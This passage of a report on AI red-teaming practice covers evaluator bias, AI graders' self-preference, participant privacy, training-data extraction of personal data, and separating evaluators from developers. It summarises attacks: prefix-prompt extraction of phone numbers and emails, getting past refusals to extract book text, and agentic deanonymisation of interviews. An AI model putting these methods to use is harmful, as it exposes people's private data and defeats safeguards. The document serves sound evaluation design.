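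These experts had built nothing, yet a short briefing about whom they were working for was enough to bias their judgments. So evaluators who have never worked on a model may still rate its failures too gently if they identify with the company that owns it. Outside evaluators may do the same for the companies that pay them. Loyalty could also make ratings too harsh, since a red team whose job is to break a model may rate every failure as severe. A courtroom has two declared opponents, but most companies have nobody whose role is to argue that the model is dangerous, so anyone is, if anything, less likely to challenge a lenient score.

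The choice of what to report leaves room for bias even when the scores are sound. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 experts who use the Static-99R, another risk scale. Experts who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting practices that conveyed the lowest possible risk. The survey cannot show whether the work changed the experts' habits or lawyers chose experts who already had them.

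The engineer has similar options. If her chatbot fails on 25 of 500 prompts, she can report a 5% failure rate. If 20 of those failures came from the 50 prompts about forged prescriptions, she could also report a 40% failure rate in that category. Both figures are correct, but they would probably lead to different decisions. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies developing the most advanced models largely control what evaluators test, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. If they are right, the company as a whole can also choose which figure to report, and moving the evaluators to another team would not change that.

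### Builders and outsiders on the same model

No published study seems to have compared the results of builders and outsiders red-teaming the same model under the same conditions. The claim that builders judge their own models too kindly therefore rests on analogy, arguments about incentives, and isolated cases such as the visual synonyms.

An easily designed experiment could measure how having built a model affects which attacks people choose and when they stop. A company would freeze one version of a model and recruit its builders, colleagues who work on other models, and outsiders with similar skills. Everyone would get the same instructions, tools and time to attack it. A separate panel, without knowing who wrote each attack, would then count the distinct failures each group found and note how soon each person abandoned an unsuccessful approach.

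Scoring would need a second stage, in which all the groups grade the same transcripts. The organisers could borrow the forensic experiment's deception by telling half the graders in each group that the transcripts came from the company's own model, and the other half that they came from a rival's. If builders were lenient only when they believed the model was theirs, loyalty or expectation would be the likely cause. If they were equally lenient with both labels, they might have a different idea of what counts as harmful. Some builders would probably recognise their model's style, so the organisers would have to ask them which model they thought they were grading.

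Suppose that in the second stage the outsiders fail half of the transcripts, the builders record 26% fewer failures, and the two groups disagree on 22% of transcripts, as the medical assessors typically did. Only about 100 transcripts would then be needed for roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if only one builder and one outsider did the grading, the result would apply only to those two people. The number of available builders would limit the experiment much more than the number of transcripts, so several companies would probably have to take part.

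### When the grader is an AI model

Companies increasingly use AI models to attack other models and to grade the answers, because people cannot read enough transcripts. A model used as a grader may favour its own outputs or those of related models, which researchers call self-preference. *RADAR* (2025), which proposes a system of several AI evaluators with different roles, claims that a grader sharing training data or parameters with the model under test needs stronger evidence before it marks an answer as harmful, and so misses more harmful answers.

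*aipsy-judge* (2026) makes a similar argument about the psychological safety of chatbots. A Gemini model that grades another Gemini model has had much the same training in being helpful, so it may not notice when helpfulness becomes harmful. The paper concludes that only an independent grader is defensible and presents its own, which a psychologist has corrected. Its researchers funded the work themselves and report no ties to any AI vendor, but they have an interest in finding existing graders inadequate.

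A more direct test found little effect. *AURA-Eval* (2026) uses a panel of three AI judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to measure how safely AI agents act. Four of the tested models came from the same companies as the judges. For each of these four, the researchers took 250 samples, replaced the judge from the same company with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and graded the samples again. The share of samples rated safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, and the confidence interval for each change included zero.

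The panel may have hidden some self-preference, because when three judges decide by majority, one judge's vote matters only if the other two disagree. If those two agree on 90% of the samples, replacing the third judge can change the result for at most 10%. A judge that wrongly passed a fifth of the disputed samples would then raise the safe rate by only two points. A company that relies on a single grader from its own model family would lack this protection. Two points are small compared with the 12.9-point gap that AURA-Eval reports between groups of models, but they could decide whether a model meets a 5% limit.

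MS-1.3-003 concerns people, so a company does not depart from it merely by using its own model as a grader, but the restriction should still cover whoever chooses the grading model and writes its instructions. If both the chatbot and the grader were trained on the engineer's examples of acceptable refusals, the grader may pass the same borderline answers that she would. A company should probably not count a grader from its own model family as separate until it has regraded a sample of transcripts with an unrelated model and obtained similar results.

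Less is known about AI models used as red-team attackers. An attacker from the same model family as its target might mostly produce attacks that the family's developers had already thought of, and so repeat their blind spots on a much larger scale. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing related and unrelated attackers on the same target.

### Remedies that need no separate team

At a company with five employees, everyone may have worked on the model. The company can still specify in writing, before testing starts, how many times to try each attack, what counts as a failure (with examples of borderline answers), how to rate severity, and which figures the report must contain. This prevents the engineer from changing the standards once she has seen the answers.

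Some evidence suggests that structured rules reduce bias. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* notes that allegiance had a weaker effect on the Static-99R, which leaves less to judgement, than on the PCL-R. But rules don't eliminate bias. The experts in the forensic experiment had all trained on both scales a few weeks earlier, and their scores still moved towards the side they thought had hired them. Strict rules can also make graders consistent without making them right. In another comparison, graduate students scored offenders more consistently than experienced clinicians did, but the clinicians' scores better predicted later violence. The clinicians had interviewed the offenders, while the students had only read their files.

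Having a second person grade the answers helps if the company looks at the direction of the disagreements as well as their number. Suppose the engineer and a colleague grade the same 500 answers and agree on 460 of them, or 92%. If she passed and he failed 33 of the other 40, she may be reporting a failure rate of 6.4% where he finds 11.6%. Random disagreement would split the 40 roughly evenly. Graders can then discuss the disputed answers and agree on a score. In the one medical trial where non-blinded assessors decided by consensus, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no bias, though they say this could be chance. Two builders of the same model may also agree and both be too lenient.

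Hiding which version of the model produced each answer has the most direct support. Someone who is not grading mixes the new version's answers with answers from older versions or other companies' models, removes names and dates, shuffles the answers, and withholds the key until all the scores are final. The engineer can then grade her own model without knowing which answers came from it. Palo Alto University similarly recommends that forensic experts, if possible, do their first scoring without knowing which side referred the case.

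In medicine, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against saving time by grading only a small sample blind and comparing the results with the ordinary scores, because such samples are too small. With a 10% failure rate, a sample of 50 answers would contain about five failures. A grader who missed 26% of them would undercount by about one, which could easily happen by chance.

Blind scoring does not correct bias in the choice of attacks. It also fails if graders recognise the model, and the engineer may well recognise a refusal she worded. The company can check this by asking graders to guess the source of each answer before it reveals the key. If they guess correctly much more often than they would by chance, the scoring was not really blind.

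## Personal data in a red-team exercise

One of the engineer's volunteers is a nurse. To test whether the chatbot will help with a forged prescription, she describes how her brother used one to get painkillers. Her message is a good test because a real user might write something similar. It also reveals her profession, her brother's addiction and a crime, and the engineer saves it on the drive that holds the training data.

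### What one exercise records

Even a small exercise produces many records. In ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation of chatbots by NIST (2025), each session paired one tester with one application, and seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Red-teamers also filled in a questionnaire, in part by describing their strategy in their own words. Field testers, who used the chatbots for everyday tasks, planned meals around their dietary restrictions, which can reveal an illness or a religion.

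A company that pays its participants also holds their contact and bank details. Different people need different parts of all this:

| Record | Personal data it may contain | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and payment records | Names, contact details, bank details | The recruiter and the finance department |
| Demographic answers | Profession, language, age band, sometimes health or ethnicity | The evaluator who compares results between groups |
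| Prompts | Details about the participant or other real people | Evaluators, and developers for the failures they have to fix |
| Outputs | The same details, and personal data from training | Evaluators, and developers for the failures they have to fix |
| Graders' notes | The grader's identity and remarks about participants | The lead evaluator |
| System logs | Account names, network addresses, session times | Security staff and whoever keeps the test system running |

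Nobody needs all of the data. To fix a refusal, the engineer needs the request and the chatbot's answer, but not the nurse's name, her age or the story about her brother.

A company can also collect less personal data. In one ARIA task, NIST's red-teamers tried to make a chatbot give away plot twists from television series, which stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. The task uses no real person's secrets to test whether a chatbot can withhold information. It can't show whether the chatbot will repeat somebody's phone number from its training data, so some exercises have to involve real personal data.

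### Naming one participant among forty

Suppose the engineer's next exercise has 40 participants. She removes their names from the transcripts but keeps profession, language and age band so that she can compare groups. Six are nurses, two of the nurses speak Polish, and one of those two is in her fifties. A transcript labelled "nurse, Polish, 50–59" can therefore have only one author.

A developer who can open both the transcript and the system log could identify the nurse within minutes. The label on the transcript doesn't include her name, but the log shows which account opened the session and when, and the account has an email address. The developer would then also know who wrote every other transcript with the same participant number, including the one about the brother.

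Most of the other participants would be just as easy to single out. Eight professions, five languages and five age bands make 200 combinations for 40 people. If every combination were equally likely, each participant would have an 82% chance (0.995³⁹) of being the only one with theirs. Real groups cluster, so the true figure would be lower. Removing language and using only two age bands would leave 16 combinations and reduce the chance to about 8%, but evaluators could no longer tell whether the chatbot fails more often in Polish. It would be better to keep language on the transcripts and use the other answers only to calculate totals for each group.

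Removing labels doesn't help if the text contains the same information. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews in which an AI system asked professionals how they used AI at work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a published work and had an AI model search the web for it. In six cases Li found the exact publication, and some were single-author dissertations. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

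In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), which also counts interviews traced to a small group of people, such as a paper's co-authors, reports 53 matches. Neither figure shows how many people an attacker could find, because Anthropic did not publish the true names. Wen and Li therefore generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose names they knew. The best AI models named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that had proved identifiable, and at least one model still found the right person in 85.3% of the sample.

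These rates would probably be lower for red-team participants. Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. An attack on a chatbot also tends to contain less biographical detail than an interview about someone's job.

A developer inside the company, however, has a much easier problem than a stranger on the web. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information, but picking one out of a list of 40 takes about 5.3. Knowing that the author is one of the six nurses provides 2.7 of those 5.3 bits. The developer may also recognise a colleague's way of writing or remember who was on leave that day. The 3.4% from public interviews is therefore a poor guide to what insiders could do with a participant list.

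### What colleagues may leave out

Companies often recruit participants from their own staff. An employee may avoid some of the most useful tests if she knows that developers will read her transcript and could work out that it is hers. If she has had depression, for example, she may know how a desperate user would write to the chatbot but not want her colleagues to see her write it. She may also not want to say in the questionnaire that a colleague's fix was useless.

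Li describes similar risks for the scientists in Anthropic's interviews. Some doubted their own technical skills, some implied criticism of their collaborators, and some described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. They told this to an AI interviewer and might have said less to someone from their own department.

No published study seems to have measured how much red-team participants hold back when developers can identify them. If they do hold back, letting developers identify them weakens the test as well as their privacy, because the missing prompts would be the personal ones that real users send. Developers could not tell from the transcripts that these prompts were missing. A company could measure the effect by randomly assigning employees to two versions of the exercise, one in which developers receive the full transcripts and one in which only evaluators do, and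 comparing how many distinct failures each group finds.

### When a model repeats its training text

If the engineer trains the chatbot on the nurse's transcript, the chatbot might repeat parts of it to a stranger. *Retracing the Past* (2025) defines training text as extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model reproduce the text exactly.

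The standard test for this uses 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of text known to be in the training data. Researchers enter the first 50 and check whether the model continues with the other 50 word for word. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) adapted this test to personal data, using English web pages that contained 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. For each one, the researchers entered 200 tokens of the page as a prompt and counted a success only if the model produced the exact address, handle or number.

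The attacks succeeded on both English-centred and multilingual models. They also worked after the researchers translated the prompts into Italian, Spanish, French and German, although the models had probably seen only the English pages. A company that tests only in English could therefore underestimate how much its model leaks. But the success rate fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, even in English. This is somewhat reassuring for the nurse, because a stranger who has never read her transcript would not know the original wording.

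All of these models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers entered the opening of a book, asked for the rest, and compared the output with the published text. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers got past the safeguards, Claude produced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%. Most of the experiments with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

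A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, while the nurse's transcript would appear once or a few times. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models memorise more as they get larger and as text is repeated more often. Repetition is not always necessary, though. NIST's April 2024 draft mentions that researchers had extracted phone numbers and conversations word for word from models whose training data contained them in only one document.

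Fine-tuning could raise or lower the nurse's risk. It often repeats the same examples several times, which makes memorisation more likely. But many fine-tuning programs train the model to predict only the answer, not the user's message, which should make the message harder to recover. The chance that a stranger will read about the nurse's brother is probably small, but the engineer can't rule it out by testing a few prompts. She can avoid the risk by rewriting the example with invented details before training on it.

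### Confirming a leak without spreading it

Some red-team exercises try to make a model leak personal data. In action MS-2.10-001, NIST suggests red-teaming to see whether a system outputs samples of its training data, reveals personal information, or gives away the location of its users or of people in its training data. A successful test creates a new copy of the data the company is trying to protect.

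Suppose a participant gets the chatbot to produce a named person's private phone number. The number is now in the transcript, where graders will see it. If the company sends all transcripts to its development staff, dozens of people may have a number that was previously one line in billions of documents. One of them may add the transcript to the training data, so that the next version is trained on the number too.

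Evaluators first have to find out whether the leak is real, because the chatbot may have memorised the number, found it through a web search or invented it. To confirm that it was memorised, someone has to check the training data. But evaluators who can read the training data can also read the personal details of millions of other people, and if they ask a developer to check, they pass the number on. A web search shows only that the number is online, and it also gives the number to the search company. Nazare and colleagues faced a related problem with the Llama and Qwen models. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the models' training data included the web pages in question, so the researchers could only infer it from the success of the attacks.

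A restricted lookup avoids most of this. The company appoints a data custodian, who works neither on the model nor on the test and who maintains a searchable index of the training data. A check would then go like this:

1. The evaluator submits the name and the number, with a reference to the transcript in which the chatbot produced them.
2. A program removes spaces and country codes from the number, so that different formats match, and searches for documents that contain both the name and the number.
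3. The evaluator receives only "yes" or "no", and perhaps the number of matching documents, but none of their text.
4. The custodian has the matching documents removed from the next training set.
5. Developers receive a description of the failure and an example with an invented person and number.

The lookup needs limits, because anyone who can submit guesses can use it to discover personal data. *Retracing the Past* describes a 2024 red-teaming method that begins by finding likely memorised text through lookups in a training database. Requiring a transcript for every query and limiting the number of queries would prevent most misuse of the lookup. Replacing the phone number with a hash, a scrambled code calculated from it, adds little protection, because a computer can quickly calculate the hash of each of the 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers.

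A "yes" does not always mean that the model memorised the data. Many companies use email addresses of the form firstname.lastname, so a model can often guess one from a person's name and employer. A correct phone number is much stronger evidence. Even given the area code, the chance of guessing the other seven digits at random is one in 10 million. *Retracing the Past* counts text as memorised only if 50 consecutive tokens match the training data, a threshold that would miss phone numbers and email addresses because they are too short.

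A "no" suggests that the chatbot invented the number or found it elsewhere, though an invented number can still belong to somebody. A company that built its chatbot on another developer's model may have no training data to search, so its evaluators would have to rely on indirect evidence, as Nazare and colleagues did.

### Consent and purpose

NIST advises organisations that collect feedback from people to follow the requirements for research on human subjects, and good practices such as informed consent and compensation. The main US federal rules on this research require review by an ethics board mostly for studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. They usually don't cover a company that tests its own chatbot with its own money, unless it works with a university that applies the rules more widely. The rules also protect only people about whom researchers collect information. A volunteer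 who only reports what a chatbot did may not count as a human subject, but one who answers questions about her health probably does.

Data-protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom covers personal data whether or not anyone calls the work research, so it has no such gap. Two of its principles matter most here. Under data minimisation, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, so the engineer should not ask for age if it makes no difference to the test. Under purpose limitation, the company may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for.

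Whether training is an incompatible purpose depends partly on what the engineer told her volunteers. Training may be part of the original purpose if her notice said "to test and improve the chatbot", but it is a new purpose if the notice said only "to test the chatbot". For a new purpose, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires her to consider, among other things, how closely the two purposes are linked, what kind of data is involved, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards exist. If she relied on the volunteers' consent, she will generally need to ask them again. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the test for reuse but kept the principle against incompatible reuse.

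The engineer could argue that training on the transcripts is very closely linked to testing, since she tests refusals in order to improve them, but the case against reusing raw transcripts seems stronger. Her volunteers expected people to read their messages, not a model to learn from them. Some of the messages concern health, which the law protects more strictly, and she can't reliably remove the words from the model after training. She can train freely on examples that she has rewritten until they no longer relate to anyone identifiable, because those are no longer personal data.

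If the company replaces the nurse's name with "participant 17" but keeps the list that connects numbers to names, EU and UK law still treats her transcript as personal data.

Consent is especially doubtful when the participants are employees. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers this unlikely when an employer asks its own staff. An employee may fear that refusing will count against her, even if nobody says so. Moving the exercise to another team helps a little because she no longer has to refuse her own team leader, but the request still comes from her employer.

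A company can instead rely on its legitimate interest in safe products, if the employees' interests do not outweigh it. Employees then have a right to object. But the company needs an additional justification for using health data and other sensitive categories. The obvious one is explicit consent, which raises the original problem with consent again. The easiest solution is to design exercises that don't require employees to reveal anything sensitive about their own lives.

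The nurse's brother has not agreed to the use of his personal data, and she cannot consent for him. NIST's actions on consent concern the people who take part in evaluations. The GDPR protects him too, although the company may not know who he is. Organisers can tell participants to use invented people, and can delete details about any real people soon after each session.

Even a clear agreement can leave participants with the wrong idea of what will happen to their words. When Li reported the six matches to Anthropic, the company replied that participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts and that redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet in the script for the general workforce, the AI interviewer assured people that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. The six scientists belonged to a different group and may have read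 something else. Still, a participant who was asked to consent to publication and also given that assurance could easily believe that publication was safe.

### Withdrawal, deletion and retention

NIST suggests letting participants withdraw or revoke their consent to the present or future use of their data in generative AI. It also suggests anonymising the data. These suggestions conflict because a company can't delete the nurse's transcript if it can't tell which one is hers. The company can do both in sequence if someone outside development keeps the list connecting names to participant numbers until a withdrawal deadline, then destroys it.

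NIST recommends a policy on how long to keep data but gives no period. The GDPR doesn't set one for red-team records either, and only requires that companies keep personal data no longer than its purpose makes necessary. A reasonable schedule might look like this:

- **Bank details and payment records:** as long as tax law requires, which for UK companies is usually six years.
- **The list of names and participant numbers:** 30 days after the last session.
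- **System logs:** 90 days, unless there is an incident to investigate.
- **Full transcripts:** until evaluators have confirmed that the fixes work.
- **Held-out prompts:** as long as the test is in use, with all personal details removed.

Even after the list is destroyed, the nurse's story may still identify her. If she asks the company on day 40 to delete the story and can point to the transcript, the company should still do so.

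Suppose the nurse withdraws on day 20. If the engineer has not yet trained on the transcript, the company has to delete it from the drive and the backups, along with the graders' notes about it and any training examples that still contain her details. This is tedious but possible. After training, the model has no single entry that the company can delete, because her text has slightly changed a very large number of parameters that thousands of other examples have also changed.

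The most reliable remedy is to return to the version of the model saved before the fine-tuning, remove her transcript from the data and repeat the training. This may be affordable for a short fine-tuning run, but rarely for pretraining. Another option is machine unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific information from a model. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which facts unlearned in English could typically still be retrieved in Spanish or Chinese. A filter can stop the chatbot from displaying certain words, but the information stays in the model. It is much cheaper to wait for the withdrawal deadline before training on anything and to record which transcripts went into each training run.

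The law is less clear about models than about transcripts. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. Much therefore depends on whether the trained model still contains the nurse's personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that this must be decided case by case. It also said that regulators could order a company to delete a model if the company had used personal data unlawfully to develop it.

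The US Federal Trade Commission has already required companies to delete models developed from personal data. According to the Commission, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' photos to develop face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms developed from children's data that it had allegedly collected without their parents' consent. In both cases the company allegedly broke the law when it collected or used the data, and neither case concerned a large language model. No regulator seems to have ordered a company to delete a model because of red-team transcripts, but the engineer's unannounced reuse would resemble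 Everalbum's use of its customers' photos.

### What a separate team leaves unchanged

If another team runs the exercise, its evaluators still see the nurse's name, the story about her brother and any phone numbers that the chatbot leaks. They may be as curious or careless as the engineer, and the nurse may hold back just as much if one of them is her manager. Using a separate team also gives no protection if it saves its transcripts on the engineer's drive, where the engineer can read them.

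The engineer could run the exercise herself with much less risk to privacy if a recruiter held the names, a custodian held the logs and she received only edited transcripts. Data Privacy, one of the two risks that NIST attaches to MS-1.3-003, is therefore a better reason to control access to records than to change who runs the test. A separate team still has some value because whoever runs a session usually learns who is taking part, and a separate team can keep the engineer from learning this and using it or passing it on.

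Separation also does not prevent a company from openly training on its employees' or participants' data. EU and UK law allow this if the company has told them, has a valid legal basis and respects their rights. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes data obtained "directly from its workforce" among the sources of training data. It also states that specialist teams outside the model development team carried out the human red-teaming and passed high-level findings to the model team. Google DeepMind does not specify what the workforce data consists of, so the card is not evidence that it includes red-team records. At any company, an employee invited to join a red team can't tell from the separation of the teams whether her transcripts will become training data, so the notice she receives before the first session has to include this information.

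## Separating the people: roles, reporting lines and checks

Suppose the chatbot company moves red-teaming from the engineer to a separate team of eight. Six months later, two of the eight have written training examples for the next version, a third has just joined from the tuning team, and their manager reports to the head of the chatbot product. The separation has ended without anyone deciding to end it, because nobody was keeping track of who worked on what. NIST asks organisations to verify that the roles are separate but gives no procedure, so a company has to devise its own.

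### A register and a rule about tasks

In the Playbook, NIST suggests documenting the roles, responsibilities and authority of everyone involved in designing, developing, deploying, assessing and monitoring an AI system. A staff register can do this with one row for each person and model, listing the person's tasks, dates and manager. It should include contractors, who often write training examples. It should also show which earlier models each model builds on. Otherwise, someone who trained the refusals in version 3 will seem to have no connection with version 4.

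The company then needs a rule about which tasks disqualify an evaluator. Job titles are a poor guide, because one "safety researcher" may train models while another only tests them. The share of working time is no better. An hour spent writing examples of good refusals can affect a red-team result more than a month spent making the servers faster. A workable rule would exclude anyone who has done any of the following for the model under test or a model it builds on:

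- chosen, written or labelled training data
- set up or started a training run
- built a filter or written the chatbot's standing instructions
- chosen which checkpoint to release

Maintaining the servers would not disqualify anyone, and neither would explaining a finding to a developer.

It is harder to decide whether people who write safety policies should help test the model. The author of the company's rule on medical documents decides what the chatbot should refuse, and she may overlook harms that her rule doesn't mention. But she didn't build the model, and she knows the rule's purpose better than anyone. She could help design the test while somebody else scores the borderline answers.

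An evaluator can also become a developer without taking on any new work. Suppose he writes a grading program for the red team, and the tuning team later uses it to reward good answers during training. His next test will then partly measure how well the model has learned to satisfy his grader. The register should therefore also list grading programs and test sets, and which teams use them.

### People who change teams

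When an engineer who trained a model joins the red team, she brings her expectations about it. A six-month waiting period is easy to administer but may be the wrong length. The refusals she trained into the model will still be there after six months if the company is still building on it, but they may be gone after two if the company has started again from a new base model. It makes more sense to keep her away from any model that inherits her work and let her test other models from her first day.

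This requires knowing what each model inherits. Google DeepMind states in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. That is useful but doesn't rule out inheritance, because developers can train an entirely new model on refusal examples written for an old one. The register should also record the reuse of training data.

An evaluator who moves to the tuning team brings his knowledge of the test, so the waiting period before he moves should depend on how long the prompts he has read stay in use. Suppose the company replaces a quarter of its held-out prompts every three months. If it always retires the oldest ones, none of the prompts he read will remain after a year. If it chooses at random, about 32% (0.75⁴) will remain after one year and 10% after two. Retiring the oldest prompts first therefore allows a much shorter wait. While he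 waits, he can work on another product or on topics that the test doesn't cover.

Waiting periods significantly reduce a red team's capacity when the company has only one model. If a team of eight recruits two developers a year and each has to wait 12 months, on average a quarter of the team can't do its main job.

### Managers, declarations and exceptions

The red team should not report to the person responsible for launching the model, who could shorten the test, cut the team's budget or give its members poor reviews. The head of security or legal could manage the team instead. The product lead should be able to correct factual errors in the red team's report, but only in attached comments. The unedited report should go directly to whoever decides on the release.

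Some conflicts of interest don't appear in any company record. An evaluator's husband may work on the tuning team, or she may have applied for a job there. The company can ask evaluators to sign a short declaration before each exercise, covering earlier work on the model, bonuses, close relationships with developers and pending job applications. The declaration should ask for facts. Asking "Can you be impartial?" is of little use, because people tend to overlook their own bias, as most of the forensic experts did.

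The company will sometimes need to make exceptions to this separation. If the only employee who speaks Polish has written training examples in Polish, the company may have to choose between using her as an evaluator and not testing in Polish at all. One named person, other than the product lead, should decide such cases and record the reason, which parts of the exercise she may work on, and when the permission ends. The record should also cover how the company will compensate for her lack of independence, perhaps by paying an outside translator to recheck her grading. The company should note the exception next to the results, so that anyone reading the failure rate for Polish knows who produced it.

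### Comparing the register with other records

A register can be wrong, because people forget to update it and a few may have reasons not to. The company should therefore compile the list of evaluators from the exercise's own records of who edited the instructions and who entered the scores. These would show, for example, if a developer had scored 50 answers as a favour.

Someone then compares these names with the authors and reviewers of code changes, with the people who can start training runs or edit training data, and with the criteria for bonuses. The results for four evaluators might look like this:

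| Register | Other records | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No work on the chatbot | Corrected a spelling mistake in code shared by all the company's models | Nothing |
| Left the tuning team two years ago, before work on this model began | Can still start training runs but hasn't done so since leaving | Remove the permission |
| No work on the chatbot | Wrote 140 of its training examples in May | Replace her and have someone else regrade her answers |
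| No work on the chatbot | A fifth of his bonus depends on launching by 30 September | Change the bonus or replace him |

The company needs to check permissions to see what a person could do and logs to see what she did. The bonus check should include the evaluators' managers. The human resources department can report the result as "yes" or "no" without revealing anybody's pay.

The comparison misses advice that an evaluator gives developers in a meeting, and training examples that a contractor submits under a shared account. AI coding tools may make changes under their own accounts, so the company also has to record who gave them the task. The most important records are those for training data and safeguards, since most code changes across the company are minor edits such as spelling corrections.

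Someone other than the product lead or the red team's manager should check that the evaluators are separate from the staff who build the model. Internal auditors are an obvious choice if the company has any. They should check before the exercise and again before the results go to whoever decides on the release, because someone may change jobs in between.

### How Google divides its evaluations

Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety* distinguishes development evaluations from assurance evaluations, and also describes red teaming and external evaluations. Development evaluations use public benchmarks or hostile requests aimed at one policy. Assurance evaluations follow a standard form for each modality, such as text or images. They cover all the safety policies as well as dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology, persuasion and cybersecurity. In red teaming, which is less structured,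 specialists in safety, policy, security and other fields attack the system. In external evaluations, independent experts can design their own tests.

Among the evaluations a company can run itself, only assurance evaluations must be done by a group outside the model development team. Google says internal teams or specialised outside firms can do the red teaming, but does not say whether the internal teams may include developers.

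Google DeepMind is more specific about its own practice. According to its Gemini 3 Pro card, the human red-teamers were outside the model development team. They covered more potential problems outside the company's strict policies than they had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no egregious concerns. The company also used automated red teaming, but does not specify in the card who ran it.

The same card describes internal safety, security and responsibility teams as partners in the model's development. If the red-teamers came from those teams, they may have helped to shape the model while being outside the model development team on the organisation chart. A register of tasks would show whether they did.

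The card gives percentages only for automated evaluations run during development. It gives the human red team's results in words, such as "similar or improved safety performance". Outsiders therefore get the most precise figures from the less independent tests. The card also doesn't identify the people who reviewed the content flagged by the automated evaluations and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. A developer might be too lenient in making that judgement.

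Google describes the datasets for assurance evaluations as "strictly managed". This wording doesn't rule out access by developers, since a company could strictly manage a dataset and still let a developer read it under supervision. The guidance's separate advice on held-out data would prevent developers from copying the evaluation data into the training set, but a developer who had read it could still write similar training examples from memory.

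### How NIST divided the ARIA pilot

NIST separated the roles more thoroughly in the ARIA pilot, where the developers worked for other organisations. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST took charge of almost everything else. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) lists recruitment, test instructions, annotators, scoring and reporting among the things NIST would supply.

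*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules for the pilot. Developers knew in advance which kinds of answers were forbidden and built their applications to avoid them. During the test, nobody on their side could help write answers, and the application could not adapt between sessions, which prevented a chatbot from learning from the first day's attacks and doing better on the second. Developers also had to describe their own tests of the application and how these differed from NIST's.

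The testers were separate from the people who judged the results. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, ran the red teaming as an event open to the public. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* encouraged red-teamers to learn the rules the applications were supposed to follow and to try each scenario several times. Under the plan, the red-teamers would not know which application they were attacking, and trained assessors would decide whether an attack had succeeded.

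NIST also asked red-teamers how many of their attacks had worked, and used their answers in a separate score. It published example scores for three combinations of application and task, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The annotators' scores for red teaming were 3.52, 3.75 and 3.74, while the red-teamers' own were 2.24, 3.34 and 3.05. These gaps suggest that a company could get a different result depending on whether it relies on its red-teamers or on separate annotators, but they don't measure bias, because the two groups answered different questions.

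Some cases remain unclear even with separate graders. In 111 of 964 risk annotations, or about 12%, the annotator could not tell whether the application had broken a rule. A company should decide beforehand how to count such answers, because whoever decides afterwards can lower the failure rate by leaving them out.

Every company needs someone to decide what counts as a pass. ARIA did not need this role because NIST does not set thresholds in its evaluations, so nobody had to decide whether an application passed. If the chatbot company's product lead can raise the 5% limit to 8% after seeing a result of 7%, separating evaluators from developers has achieved very little. The company should set the limit before the test and require the same written approval for any later change as for a staffing exception.

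### Independent checks in software and banking

Other industries worked out similar arrangements long before generative AI. In independent verification and validation, a practice in software engineering, a separate group checks whether developers have built a system correctly and whether it does what its users need. IEEE 1012, the engineering standard that NIST cites in the Playbook, distinguishes three kinds of independence:

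- **Technical independence** means that the reviewers did not develop the system, and that they form their own understanding of the problem it is supposed to solve.
- **Managerial independence** means that they belong to a separate organisation, which chooses what to examine, how and when. They can report their findings without the developers' approval.
- **Financial independence** means that the developers do not control their budget.

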